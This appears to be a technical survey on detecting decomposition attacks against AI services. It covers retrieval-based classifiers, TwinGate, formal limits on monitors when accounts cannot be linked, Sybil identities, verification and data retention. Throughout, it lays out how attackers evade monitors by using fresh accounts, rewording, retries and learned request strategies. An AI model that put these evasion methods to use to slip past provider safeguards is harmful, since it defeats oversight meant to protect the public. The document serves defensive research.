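Ordinary embedding models are trained to group texts by topic. The steps of one task often cover different topics, so splitting them across clusters is hard to avoid. Liao and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to sell fake concert tickets and asks about ticket security features, printing images at home, photos for online listings and resale sites. An ordinary model would group the printing question with other people's printer problems. The difficulty comes from the questions' different topics rather than their wording, and a larger embedding model doesn't remove it.

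Liao and colleagues therefore trained a small model to match questions by the task they serve. They started from MiniLM, an open embedding model with 22 million parameters, and gave it pairs of questions from the same task. For each pair x and x′, the training minimises

loss = −log [ exp(s(x, x′)/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ) ]

Here s is the similarity of two embeddings, τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity, and the sum runs over the pair itself and comparisons with questions from other tasks. The loss falls as the two questions in a pair move closer together and questions from different tasks move apart. Half of the 1,548 basic training tasks were harmless, so the model learned to recognise shared purposes in general, not only criminal ones. Training took less than an hour on one graphics card.

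The resulting defence, called retrieve-then-classify, has two stages. The retriever searches a bank of past queries for the few most likely to serve the same task as the new one. A guard model then processes the new query together with these neighbours, identifies the task they seem to serve together, and labels it harmful or benign.

On reworded questions from new tasks, the trained retriever found 65% of the related questions in its first ten results, compared with 53% for the original MiniLM and 59% for a general embedding model more than 25 times as large. Training for the right kind of similarity evidently improved retrieval more than using a larger model did.

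### Crowds and look-alikes

A live service has to find the related questions among many unrelated ones. Liao and colleagues tested this by adding 50,000 real user queries from WildChat to the bank. They used 2,005 questions from 334 new tasks as probes and checked whether the top match came from the same task as the probe. Half of the tasks were harmful. They then made the search harder with questions from 24 competing tasks, five look-alikes for each probe, or both. A look-alike is a question close to the probe but from another task.

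| Contents of the bank | Trained retriever | Original MiniLM | Harrier (0.6 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 real queries | 95.7% | 88.2% | 89.3% |
| With 24 competing tasks | 91.0% | 85.3% | 88.3% |
| With five look-alikes per probe | 77.2% | 69.7% | 73.0% |
| With both | 77.2% | 69.4% | 72.7% |

Adding 50,000 ordinary, unrelated queries did little damage, and five well-chosen look-alikes did far more. This suggests that padding with random topics is a weak way to evade detection, but that detection may be harder on sensitive subjects where many people ask similar questions for different reasons. The researchers chose the look-alikes with their own retriever, which made them particularly hard for that retriever, but it still ranked first.

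The average also hides a large gap between harmless and harmful probes. With both kinds of interference, the five retrievers tested found a correct top match for 88.0% to 95.7% of the harmless probes but only 51.3% to 62.2% of the harmful ones, which the method is meant to catch. This may be because the harmful tasks in the collection resemble each other more than the harmless ones do. If so, some of the errors are less serious than they look, because a top match from a different harmful task may still lead the guard model to the right verdict.

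In a separate test of the guard model's verdicts, Llama 3.1 8B recognised 49.5% of the queries from harmful tasks when given one retrieved neighbour and 76.5% when given five. It reached 77.5% when the researchers supplied five questions that were actually from the same task. A better retriever would therefore add little in that test, and most of the remaining misses come from the guard model. The larger Qwen3-14B had fewer false alarms but recognised only 58.5% of the queries.

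The false positive rate on harmless queries was 9.0% with Llama and 3.5% with Qwen3-14B. Both rates are too high for automatic blocking because the errors add up over a user's queries.

Even these rates may be optimistic, because the guard test didn't include the 50,000 real queries. Every harmless query in the test came from a harmless task whose other questions were also in the bank, and those questions could make the innocent purpose clear. Most real questions have no related questions in the bank, but the retriever still returns the five nearest entries, which may be sensitive questions from five strangers. The guard is instructed to call unrelated bundles benign, but nobody has measured how reliably it does so in live traffic. Liao and colleagues warn about this kind of overblocking and present the method as a tool for monitoring and triage, not as a complete defence.

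### Blocking without a language model

*TwinGate* also matches requests by purpose and ignores account data, but it decides without a language-model judge. It runs two small encoders on every request. One is an ordinary embedding model that captures the literal meaning, and the other is trained to place the fragments of one harmful task close together. The system stores both results and its verdict for every request.

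The system first checks whether the new request has nearly the same literal meaning as an earlier one. If so, it gives the new request the same verdict. Otherwise, it finds the nearest earlier request in the purpose encoder's space and blocks the new one if the two are close enough. Without the first check, the system could block a popular harmless question just because someone had asked it before.

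*TwinGate*'s training pulls together only fragments of harmful tasks and uses harmless requests only as examples to push those fragments away from. Liao and colleagues also group harmless tasks, because their guard model still has to judge each group. *TwinGate* treats closeness as evidence of an attack, so groups of harmless requests would cause false alarms. Performance collapsed when its developers pulled harmless requests together as well. It also suffered when they left the original harmful request out of the training data. That request gives dissimilar fragments a common point to move toward, although it never appears in the traffic during testing.

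On harmful tasks absent from its training data, the system stopped at least one request in about 77% of attacks while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. On average it first stepped in at request 2.65, so the attacker had received one or two answers by then. Requiring more neighbours before a block made the system slower to react and less sensitive:

| Close neighbours required | Attacks caught | Average position of the first block |
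|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 2.65 |
| 2 | 73% | 3.40 |
| 3 | 51% | 4.11 |

The first fragment of a new kind of attack always passes, because nothing related is in the store yet. If an attacker needs only two answers, the defence will often act too late.

The 0.2% rate is per request, so a user who sends 100 harmless requests could have up to an 18% chance of a false block if errors are independent. The harmless test data came from general instruction collections, filtered to remove anything unsafe, and is easier than matched controls. Matched controls would probably cause more false blocks, because one neighbour is enough for a block and no judge considers an explanation.

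The system resisted most attacks, even from attackers who adapted to it. An automated decomposition attack that succeeded in about 99% of cases without a defence succeeded in 9% with it. Rewording every fragment raised this to 16%, and an attacker with a full copy of the purpose encoder reached 18%. More attempts didn't help, because the system also stores failed attempts and each one makes the next easier to recognise. This agrees with what Brown and colleagues saw in their red-team exercise. But the same attack program had produced the harmful training data, so the system may work less well against people who divide tasks in other ways. Performance fell only slightly when the developers tested on fragments from a model they had left out of training, but that model was closely related to one they had included.

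*TwinGate* also offers a mathematical limit on evasion. To stay unnoticed, an attacker has to keep every two fragments at least some angle r apart in the purpose space, and all of them must lie within an angle R of the harmful goal to be of any use. If the space has d effective dimensions, the number of fragments that fit is at most

n ≤ (2R/r)ᵈ

The bound comes from a packing argument, like counting how many oranges fit into a crate. It gives little protection in practice, because with 2R/r = 2 and 20 dimensions it allows over a million fragments, and a typical attack needs only a few. The tests are better evidence of robustness than the bound.

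Speed is the design's clearest advantage. On four A100 graphics cards, it handled more than 1,700 requests per second, compared with about 200 for monitors built on models with around seven billion parameters. One card with 40 gigabytes of memory can search about six million stored requests before it slows sharply. At full speed, though, six million requests arrive in about an hour, so an attacker could wait until the early fragments are gone.

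The developers therefore merge similar stored requests and delete those that have gone longest without a match. They tested this with attacks whose fragments were as far apart in the traffic as possible. Detection remained good when the number of stored entries was 25% of the number of requests, began to suffer at 15% and fell badly at 10%. At 25%, the same card would cover about four hours of traffic at full speed. Covering a month would take far more storage and mean keeping traces of everyone's requests for that long. Even then, the system could recognise that requests fit together but not whether anyone combines the answers outside the service.

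## The limit when accounts cannot be linked

Sun and colleagues calculated what a defender loses by not knowing who is combining the answers when attackers can open unlinked accounts. In their model, a service that can't recognise its honest users by their history can stop such attacks only by refusing many people who want the same things for harmless reasons. Each retry the service allows weakens the protection.

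### Who sends the requests and who receives the answers

A **visible group** is a set of requests that the service can link under its own rules, using evidence such as account names, timing and network routing. An **access coalition** is a party that can combine all the answers it receives. An attacker with five unlinked accounts is one coalition spread over five visible groups. A shared login can be one visible group that contains several coalitions.

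A **matched control** is a harmless request for the same capability as an attack step. Its answer would be just as useful to the attacker, but the person who receives it never combines it with the attack's other pieces.

The idea of combining harmless answers predates this model. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) introduced decomposition attacks and worked out how much usefulness a model loses if a defence guarantees a limit on what leaks. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), a weak model obtained a stronger model's solutions to harmless related tasks and used them as examples for solving a malicious one. An attacker can do that last step on a private computer, where the service that supplied the solutions cannot monitor it. Sun and colleagues add the question of which accounts might be sharing answers.

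### Identical traffic from one attacker and from strangers

Suppose the four suspicious turns of the running example come from four new accounts. In one case, a single attacker opened all four accounts and combines the answers. In the other, four strangers each need one of the pieces for their own work. Both cases have the same wording, order, timing and account data, and a monitor that adds up all traffic reaches a score of 2.0 in either.

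The proof takes the requests in order. The first request is identical in the two worlds, so a monitor that uses the same random numbers in both makes the same decision about it. The history before the second request is then identical too, so the monitor again makes the same decision, and so on through the last request. If the monitor allows all four requests, the attacker has completed the task in one world, while nobody has in the other.

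A more capable monitor has the same limit. Draft answers, embeddings and a model's internal activations are all computed from the requests, so they also match in the two worlds. A monitor that blocks everything stops the attack, but it can't determine whether there was one.

The argument leaves room for weaker evidence, because attackers and strangers may not produce the same traffic equally often. An attacker's accounts might send requests at shorter intervals, for example, or use similar wording. *The Oversight Gap* gives a formula for such intermediate cases. It studies monitors that read a single transcript, but the mathematics holds for any two sources of observations:

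best balanced accuracy = ½ + ½ × distance

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of attacks the monitor catches and the share of harmless cases it lets through. The distance is the largest difference between the two sources' probabilities for any set of observations. It ranges from 0, when the sources can't be told apart, to 1, when their observations never overlap.

If attackers and strangers produce each pattern of traffic equally often, the distance is 0 and the best monitor does no better than a coin flip. If differences in timing and wording raise the distance to 0.2, the best monitor is 60% accurate. The same reasoning implies that recall can exceed the false positive rate by at most the distance, so with a distance of 0.2 and a false positive rate of 1%, a monitor would catch at most 21% of attacks.

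### What protection costs when attackers get one attempt

Sun and colleagues next worked out the best possible trade-off between stopping attacks and refusing honest users. Their ideal defender has the full history of requests, the exact visible groups, unlimited computing power and perfect knowledge of what each request provides. The only thing it doesn't know is who combines the answers. Any real monitor working from the same requests has less information, so it can't do better.

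The basic formula assumes that the attacker sends each request once and that roles are interchangeable, meaning that nothing in the traffic indicates which of several requests for the same capability is the attacker's.

An attack fails if one necessary piece is missing, so the cheapest defence is to block the piece that the fewest honest users want. Suppose a task needs three capabilities, which 10, 20 and 50 harmless users also request. Blocking the first capability for everyone stops the attack at the cost of 10 honest refusals. If the service accepts only five refusals on average, it can apply the block half the time, and half the attacks succeed. Over a whole collection of tasks, this gives

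minimum attack success = 1 − β/d

Here β is the share of matched controls, which are honest requests, that the service is willing to deny, and d is the share it would have to deny to stop every task. If β is at least d, the attack success rate can be zero. With d = 0.0506 and β = 0.01, the lowest possible rate is 1 − 0.01/0.0506, or 80.24%. A service that denies 1% of the matched controls therefore stops at most about one attack in five.

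The ideal defender reaches this minimum by making one secret random choice per campaign. With a probability of about 20%, it blocks one necessary capability for every task, and otherwise it blocks nothing. Making a separate random choice for each task would give the same success rate for any one task, but an attacker satisfied with any of several tasks would succeed more often.

### Honest users who return and honest users who appear once

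The value of d depends heavily on how honest requests are spread across visible groups. Sun and colleagues calculated two extremes for 91 tasks and 11,393 matched controls.

In the best case for the defender, all harmless requests for a given capability come from one stable group, such as a company account whose staff regularly need the same kind of code. For each task, the defender picks one capability the task requires, refuses the first request for it from any unfamiliar group, and allows that group's later requests. The defender therefore refuses one harmless request per task, or 91 out of 11,393 (0.80%). An attacker who uses a new account for every request is always unfamiliar and never gets the chosen capability, so no attack succeeds.

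In the worst case, every honest user also arrives in a new group. The defender then cannot infer intent from unfamiliarity and has to refuse everyone who asks for the chosen capability. Even if the defender chooses the least requested piece of each task, this means 1,998 refusals, or 17.54% of the matched controls.

Sun and colleagues also sampled 800 random groupings between these extremes. When the policy of refusing unfamiliar groups was allowed to deny 1% of matched controls, median attack success was 80.24%, the same as in the worked case. Success ranged from 36% at the 5th percentile to 91% at the 95th. A policy that made fuller use of each group's history did better when honest groups recurred, so these figures are not strict minimums.

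A builder can roughly estimate the harm of treating new accounts more strictly by counting how many requests for a sensitive capability come from accounts with an established record of similar requests. If most do, the policy will do little harm, but if most come from accounts that appear once, it will mainly hurt honest newcomers.

### How retries wear the defence down

If an attacker can try each piece up to R times, the defender has to block all R attempts. Under interchangeable roles, honest users with the same request retry as well, and the defender refuses them R times too. The formula becomes

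minimum attack success = 1 − β / (d × [R − (R − 1)β])

For small β, the bracket is close to R, so sixteen attempts reduce the protection to about a sixteenth. The subtracted term is a small correction for retries, which also add to the total number of honest requests. The table gives the results when the service denies 1% of these requests.

| Attempts per piece | Minimum attack success, d = 0.0506 | Minimum attack success, recurring honest groups (d = 0.0080) |
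|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.24% | 0% |
| 2 | 90.07% | 37.09% |
| 4 | 95.02% | 68.46% |
| 16 | 98.75% | 92.10% |

Even the favourable case deteriorates quickly, but the rise in minimum attack success depends on counting refused requests. Sun and colleagues also derived a version that counts each honest user once, and only if all of that user's attempts fail. If the service accepts 1% of honest users failing this way, minimum attack success stays at 80.24% however many retries it allows. The sixteen-attempt case in the table leaves only 0.063% of honest users without an answer. The same policy looks much worse when measured by refused requests than by people who never get an answer, so a builder should decide which of the two to limit.

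Keeping attack success at 80.24% requires the defender to refuse every rewording of the chosen capability. The ideal defender can do this because it can identify exactly what each request provides. A real monitor's decisions vary with wording, so each rewording gives the attacker another chance. Suppose a task needs four pieces and each attempt has an independent 50% chance of getting through. The attacker completes the task in 6% of cases with one attempt per piece, 32% with two and 88% with five. With enough retries, the success rate approaches 100% unless at least one piece cannot be obtained in any form.

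Attackers can also learn which requests get through. Sun and colleagues simulated this with Thompson sampling, a standard method that tries several options and increasingly favours those that have worked. The options differed in wording, padding and choice of account, and the attacker saw only whether the service allowed or blocked each request. Across 3,072 simulated settings with a single attempt per piece, median attack success was 99.4% after learning, compared with 47.2% for an attacker who never changed approach and 99.8% for one who knew all the probabilities in advance.

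The defender can't learn in the same way, because a block doesn't show whether it stopped an attacker or an honest user. But the simulation assumes that the odds stay fixed and that the service is in the same clean state for every attempt. The second assumption fails if a monitor keeps a record of failed attempts by subject. Such a record made repeated attempts easier to detect in the tests by Brown and colleagues and in *TwinGate*.

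### The experiment with 91 tasks

To test real monitors against these limits, Sun and colleagues needed tasks that a service refuses as a whole but helps with in pieces. They generated synthetic programming tasks with unauthorised cyber purposes and ran them only in a local sandbox. Two commercial models refused all 491 tasks that entered the final procedure. An open model with its refusals removed couldn't complete the tasks alone, but it could split them into requests that the protected service answered.

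For 262 tasks, the answers worked and fitted together. The main collection contains the 91 of these tasks in which every piece had at least ten matched controls, for a total of 365 pieces. A harmless request counted as a control only if a model's answer to it passed the same automated tests as the answer to the attack's request.

The researchers then rotated which request for each piece counted as the attacker's, without changing any of the traffic, so a monitor couldn't succeed by recognising the style of the attack requests. Because the rotation makes the roles interchangeable by design, the experiment can't show whether they are interchangeable in real traffic.

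The comparison covered ten policies: no defence, eight monitors that a service could build, and a privileged policy that had exact information about what each request provided. A policy could deny at most 1% of matched controls and block at most 0.5% of ordinary, unrelated requests. The main test used 21 of the 91 tasks because the others were used for training, calibration and the attacker's practice. Each attack request got one attempt.

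The table shows selected results, and its last row is for a reference policy with full information. The row for separate visible groups comes from a companion test on other tasks, in which the attacker used a fresh identity for every request.

| Policy | Attack success | Matched controls denied | Unrelated requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Language model judges a running summary and related requests | 97.64% | 0.64% | 0.14% |
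| Requests matched to known capabilities | 93.88% | 1.42% | 0% |
| Exact knowledge of capabilities, pooled over all traffic | 0% | 22.34% | 0% |
| Exact knowledge of capabilities, kept per visible group | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Exact knowledge of capabilities and of who combines the answers | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The running-summary monitor was the best policy within both limits, but it stopped fewer than one attack in forty. Three other monitors let slightly fewer attacks succeed but denied too many matched controls. The remaining four blocked no attacks at their calibrated settings.

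With exact knowledge, the results depend heavily on the unit of accumulation. The pooled version records every capability released to any user and refuses any request that would complete a task. Because it treats all users as one person, it keeps refusing honest requests that happen to complete a task when combined with other users' unrelated requests. Keeping a separate record for each visible group avoids these false alarms but misses an attacker who uses fresh identities, since no group ever holds more than one of the attacker's pieces.

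Part of the 22.34% comes from the defender having to decide before later requests arrive. With hindsight, the defender could have stopped the same attacks by denying 17.12% of the controls, compared with 22.35% in the matching live run.

The realistic monitors were often good at recognising sensitive capabilities. Five of the eight scoring methods separated requests for these capabilities from ordinary traffic with an AUC between 0.969 and 0.989. But the monitors were poor at distinguishing attackers from honest users who wanted the same thing. Sun and colleagues tried 1,381 threshold settings on eleven task families that the monitors had not seen in training. In the median setting, a monitor blocked attack requests only 1.03 times as often as matched controls.

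Badly chosen thresholds explain little of this. Even when the researchers picked the best threshold for those families in hindsight, attack success was 96.29% at a 1% denial limit and 60.25% at a 10% limit. Attack success reached zero only when the monitor denied 65.40% of the matched controls.

An easier version of the test confirmed that a defence could succeed under favourable conditions. When attackers had one attempt, a simple word-based classifier limited their success rate to 8.75%, and the monitor that matched requests to known capabilities kept it at zero. With one retry, the success rate rose to almost 99% against both defences, and with five attempts every attack succeeded.

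### Fresh accounts helped attackers more than padding

The learning attackers could add harmless requests, change the wording and choose which accounts to use. The most successful combination used a fresh visible group for every request and no padding. In the companion test, Sun and colleagues tried a learned profile with some padding. This profile changed attack success in only 4 of 720 comparisons, by less than one percentage point each.

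Padding adds little here because a new account has no suspicious history to dilute. If the monitor pools all traffic, a few extra harmless requests among hundreds of thousands also make no difference. *TwinGate* reports a similar result for harmless text mixed into the requests themselves. Attack success was between 2% and 10%, depending on where the harmful fragment appeared, compared with about 9% without mixing.

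This suggests context reset is by far the strongest of the three tactics when new accounts are free and nothing links them. Dilution and interleaving matter more to attackers who must stay in one conversation or account. A better aggregation rule still helps against those attackers, but it may lead others to open new accounts.

Attackers wouldn't need many groups. In the companion test, campaigns against an undefended service took about 3.5 requests on average, each from its own group. Even against the monitor that refused the most, attackers who could try each piece five times used only 5.4 groups on average. But new identities were free in the experiment, so it doesn't show how attackers would behave if each one were expensive.

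Large networks of fraudulent accounts already exist. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes proxy services that resell access to Claude and spread the traffic across many such accounts and third-party cloud platforms. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and new accounts replaced banned ones, according to Anthropic as quoted by The Hacker News (2026).

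The customers in these cases wanted to train their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation, which takes far more requests than a typical decomposition attack. The cases are good evidence that determined actors can obtain new accounts in bulk, but weaker evidence that such accounts stay unlinkable, since Anthropic evidently connected thousands of them to one network. An attacker who needs only five accounts leaves much less evidence that could link them.

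### How far the result reaches

The two-worlds argument holds for any monitor that uses only requests and account data, but the percentages depend on further assumptions, above all that roles are interchangeable. Public data don't show how honest people with sensitive requests are spread across accounts, or who shares answers with whom, so Sun and colleagues had to assume both. The 80.24% figure therefore illustrates the trade-off and is not a forecast for any real service.

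The number of honest requests a service has to block also depends on how many honest users want each piece. On the eleven unseen families, with only one matched control per attack request, the running-summary monitor held attack success to 40% at one attempt, but it rose to 84% at five. If no honest user needs one of the pieces, the service can block it without refusing any honest request, so it makes sense to look for the least commonly needed step of a dangerous task before trying to detect the whole task. If several tasks share a step, blocking it stops them all. When Sun and colleagues let 80% of the pieces serve more than one task, the share of matched controls blocked to stop every attack fell from 17.54% to 13.41%.

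A defence that often refuses some honest users can still affect only a small share of all traffic. In one replay, matched controls made up 0.061% of harmless requests. The pooled policy with exact knowledge denied a quarter of the controls on those tasks, which would amount to only about 16 in every 100,000 harmless requests. Sun and colleagues warn against counting this way because it hides how often honest users who need help with such tasks are refused. A provider might reasonably accept that refusal rate for a few capabilities with catastrophic potential, but for ordinary security work it would mean regularly refusing the engineers who defend computer systems.

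The tasks all come from one field, and because they are synthetic, they may not resemble real attacks. The realistic monitors were also weaker than a large provider's would be. The four that used a language model as a judge gave a 2-billion-parameter model at most 400 characters of each request. The adapted version of *TwinGate* received only the first 64 tokens of requests that typically ran to more than 1,000. Even after the researchers repaired its input, no usable threshold kept it within both limits. These results are therefore weak evidence of how well a stronger monitor would recognise attacks. But the policy with exact knowledge did not have these weaknesses and still had to deny 22.34% of matched controls, so recognising attacks better would not by itself remove the limit.

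The experiment also let monitors see only the requests. Reading the model's replies could improve recognition, and filtering them could make the pieces less useful, but replies generated from the same requests add no evidence about who combines the pieces. Information from outside the request stream, such as a verified identity, can provide that evidence.

Clustering and purpose matching did much better in their own tests because the traffic in those tests contained more evidence. In Brown and colleagues' tests, the subtasks shared features because they served a common goal, and few honest users asked for the same capabilities, so a cluster of suspicious requests was real evidence of an attack. In terms of the earlier formula, the distance between attack traffic and harmless traffic was well above zero. Brown and colleagues say that clustering helps when the fragments leave enough repeated,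 related evidence.

Their monitor got credit for catching a campaign after one refusal, even if the attacker might have obtained the same piece on a second try. Sun and colleagues counted an attack as stopped only if the attacker never obtained all the pieces. A monitor could therefore score well on the first measure and poorly on the second.

*TwinGate*'s low false positive rate came from a test without matched controls, so it doesn't show that the system can tell an attacker from an honest user who needs the same fragment. Both systems remain useful against attackers who reuse wording, work on one target from many accounts or ask for things that few honest people want. An attacker avoids leaving these traces by making only one request per account, wording each request differently and asking only for pieces that many honest users also request.

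## Making a fresh start costly: identity, retention and privacy

An attacker who sends one ordinary-looking request from each of several new accounts gives a monitor almost nothing to add up. A service can respond by collecting evidence from outside the requests, such as who pays for an account, or by making new accounts harder to obtain. Sun and colleagues list reliable account linkage, reputation, payment, rate limits and privacy-preserving credentials as possible sources of such evidence. They also suggest limiting what attackers can obtain, for example by restricting the tools available to users. They did not test these measures, and they note that all of them reduce users' access.

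### One person, many identities

Security researchers call the use of many identities by one actor a Sybil attack. Douceur described the problem for peer-to-peer networks in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). These networks often store copies of a file on several computers so that no single malicious computer can destroy it. If one computer joins under ten identities, it may end up holding every copy.

Douceur proved that a network without a trusted central authority can't stop one attacker from holding many identities under realistic conditions. If the network admits an identity only after it solves a computing puzzle, an attacker with ρ times the computing power of the weakest honest member can support ρ identities. If the network tests identities one after another, the same machine can solve every puzzle and create an unlimited number of them. Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't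 help, because attackers who control enough identities to vouch can admit as many others as they like. Puzzles are also harder for honest people with slower computers. *Distributed Computing Column 43* points out that a determined attacker can easily have far more computing power than an honest user with an outdated PC.

An AI provider is better placed because it is itself a central authority that decides who gets an account. It still has to tie each account to something scarce and prevent reuse, or an attacker could verify any number of accounts with one passport. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), OpenAI accepted each government ID for only one organisation in any 90 days. This limits one passport to about four new organisations a year, but it also delays a consultant who sets up accounts for two clients in the same month.

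### What 300 requests would cost

Suppose an attack takes 300 suspicious requests, the monitor lets each account make ten of them, and a new account costs 20 dollars, including any subscription, phone number or verification. The attacker needs 30 accounts and pays 600 dollars:

cost = (requests needed ÷ requests per account) × price per account = (300 ÷ 10) × 20 = 600

The aggregation rule matters as much here as the price. If the monitor allows only five suspicious requests per account, the attack costs 1,200 dollars. Honest users still pay 20 dollars each, but more of them reach the limit by accident.

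Charging 20 dollars per account does little against small attacks. The campaigns in Sun and colleagues' companion test took about 3.5 requests on average, each from its own account, so an average campaign would cost about 70 dollars. A price high enough to deter that attacker would also deter many students.

If a stolen account sells for 2 dollars, the 300 requests cost 60 dollars instead of 600. The account also keeps its age and payment history, so checks meant to expose new accounts make the thief look trustworthy. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports thefts of business customers' credentials and says they are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. A sudden change in an account's requests is therefore a better sign of theft than its age or payment history.

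Resellers lower the price further by spreading the cost of accounts over many customers. Suppose a reseller opens 20,000 accounts at 20 dollars each, about as many accounts as in the largest network Anthropic has described. If they handle ten million requests before the provider bans them, the total of 400,000 dollars works out to 4 cents per request, or 12 dollars for the whole attack. The reseller also mixes many customers' requests in each account, so a per-account score combines the behaviour of unrelated customers. But a provider that identifies the network can cut off all of the reseller's customers at once.

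### What each measure hinders

A fresh start can mean a new session, a new account or a switch to another app that uses the same model. The measures differ in which of these they make harder.

| Measure | Fresh start it hinders | Who else it burdens |
|---|---|---|
| Verified identity or organisation | New accounts opened by the same person or company | People without accepted documents, or with good reasons to stay anonymous |
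| Payment history | Free accounts, and several accounts on one card | People without a card, and families or colleagues who share one |
| Account age | Accounts opened just before an attack | Every newcomer |
| End-user identifiers | New sessions inside another company's app | App developers, and people who share a login |
| Rate limits that survive a new session | New sessions, and new accounts if the limit covers a network address | Heavy users, and people on shared networks |
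| Privacy-preserving credentials | Several accounts for one person | People whom the issuer can't or won't certify |
| Capabilities reserved for approved users | New sessions and new accounts alike | Honest specialists without approval |

None of these measures stops an attacker from taking part of the task to another provider or to an open model.

Attackers can meet an account-age rule by waiting. If a subscription costs 20 dollars a month and the service trusts only accounts with three months of payments, 30 accounts cost 1,800 dollars instead of 600. Honest newcomers have to wait just as long. A gentler rule admits newcomers immediately but allows them fewer sensitive requests.

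A rate limit makes an attacker either wait or pay for more accounts, so it is of little use when accounts are free. With a limit of ten sensitive requests per account per day, an attack that needs 300 takes 30 days on one account or one day on 30 accounts.

Limits per network address catch new accounts opened from the same place, but they also group strangers together. If 500 students share a school's address, each sends ten messages a day, and 1% of those messages register an accidental hit, the address collects 50 hits daily. A shared library computer causes the same error on a smaller scale. Hits from a shared address should therefore lead to a closer look at the next request, not to a block. Changes outside the service's control can also make network addresses less informative. Douceur warned that proposed privacy extensions to the internet's addressing system would undermine systems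 that used addresses as identities.

With a privacy-preserving credential, an issuer such as a bank checks a person once. The person can then prove to the AI service that they passed the check without revealing their name. If the credential produces a new, unlinkable token for each request, the service can limit the number of tokens but can't connect the requests, so no score accumulates. If it produces one fixed pseudonym for each service, the monitor can keep a score for that pseudonym and recognise a second account opened with the same credential. The issuer is then the central authority in Douceur's sense, and the scheme is only as reliable as the issuer's checks. People can also sell or steal credentials.

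### What providers check

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks the company is introducing for a few uses, including access to certain capabilities. Individuals show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes similar checks for certain models and programs. OpenAI may compare a company's details with registration or tax records.

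Many people use a model through another company's app, so the provider may see thousands of users as one customer. OpenAI recommends that apps attach a stable "safety identifier" to each user's requests, such as a code computed from the user's email address. OpenAI can then delay one user's answers for extra checks, or block that user without cutting off the whole app. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI sends it a warning. The organisation loses access to the model if such requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. The restrictions on individual identifiers currently apply to risky biological or chemical activity. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a service that passes such identifiers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

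These identifiers only partly prevent context resets. They are optional, and an app has to send the same value in each session and through each of OpenAI's interfaces. For visitors who haven't logged in, OpenAI's *Safety best practices* lets the app send a session ID instead, so a visitor who starts a new session gets a new identity. OpenAI also asks apps to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts, which leaves the Sybil problem to the apps' developers. OpenAI can't currently unblock an individual identifier, so a mistaken block on a shared login would affect everyone using that login until the app issued a new identifier.

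Both companies also reserve some capabilities for approved users. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Claude Fable 5.2 as generally available and Claude Mythos 5.2 as limited to approved partners. The earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, but Fable had extra safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology. In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model for vetted defenders. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams after verification. OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Astra, giving its full cybersecurity capabilities only to a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure (Fortune, 2026).

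An approved tier is effective against new accounts because opening more of them doesn't give access to the reserved capability. It also moves many honest specialists out of the general traffic, so the service can refuse sensitive requests from unknown accounts while turning away fewer honest users. Refusals of honest users were the main obstacle in Sun and colleagues' analysis. The tier still leaves out honest people whom the provider has not approved, such as freelance security testers and students. It gives no protection if the general model supplies all the necessary pieces, and it makes approved accounts more valuable to thieves.

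Providers also ban accounts that belong to resellers' networks, and outside information can help identify these accounts. OpenAI receives reports of fraud and abuse from security partners, and these reports may link accounts whose requests have nothing visible in common. But a ban costs an attacker only as much as a replacement account.

### How long the evidence lasts

A score for an account, a bank of past queries or a cluster of similar requests can go back only as far as the service's stored data. The table combines rules from Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* and *How long do you store my data?* and from OpenAI's developer documentation.

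| Data | Retention period |
|---|---|
| Business customers' prompts and answers on Anthropic's most capable models | 30 days by default |
| Consumer chats with Claude that the user deletes | Up to 30 days after deletion |
| Claude chats that Anthropic's systems flag as policy violations | Up to 2 years |
| Safety scores for flagged Claude chats | Up to 7 years |
| OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs for developers' requests | Up to 30 days by default |

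Both companies keep data longer when the law requires it. Anthropic applies the same two- and seven-year limits to flagged chats in organisations' accounts.

Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule for business customers in June 2026, together with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so it could detect attacks that span many requests, such as repeatedly trying slight variations of a prompt.

The aggregation rule determines whether 30 days of retention is enough. If a score halves every week, a suspicious turn of 0.5 adds less than 0.03 to it after 30 days, so deleting the turn loses very little. A counter meant to keep hits for a year would lose most of its evidence. An attacker who sends one suspicious request every 31 days would never have two in the store at once.

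The scores kept for seven years don't close this gap, because they cover only chats that the system has already flagged. The four suspicious turns in the running example, spread over four chats, might never trigger a flag, and their scores could be deleted with the text. A builder who wants to keep weak signs for a long time therefore needs a separate retention rule for unflagged scores.

### What a zero-retention contract leaves visible

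Some business customers have contracts under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts or answers after processing. The provider's classifiers still run on each request as it arrives, and an app normally sends the earlier turns of a conversation along with the latest one, so a monitor can still add up scores within a conversation or have a model read the whole history. But the score starts from zero in each new session, even on the same account. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) confirms that the company's existing safety systems for these customers judge each interaction individually.

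Under zero retention, OpenAI still collects billing information and usage statistics that contain no customer content, and these can reveal a sudden jump in volume. It is less certain whether safety scores remain. OpenAI's ordinary abuse logs can hold classifier outputs as well as text, and zero retention removes customer content from those logs. Keeping one number per account would be enough to continue a running sum, so a builder should find out whether the contract allows it. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, advises customers to ask the same question about metadata and safety signals.

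Zero retention also has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material for staff to review. After written notice, it can also withdraw zero retention from a customer for a particular model. Its staff may then read content that the classifiers flag if OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk.

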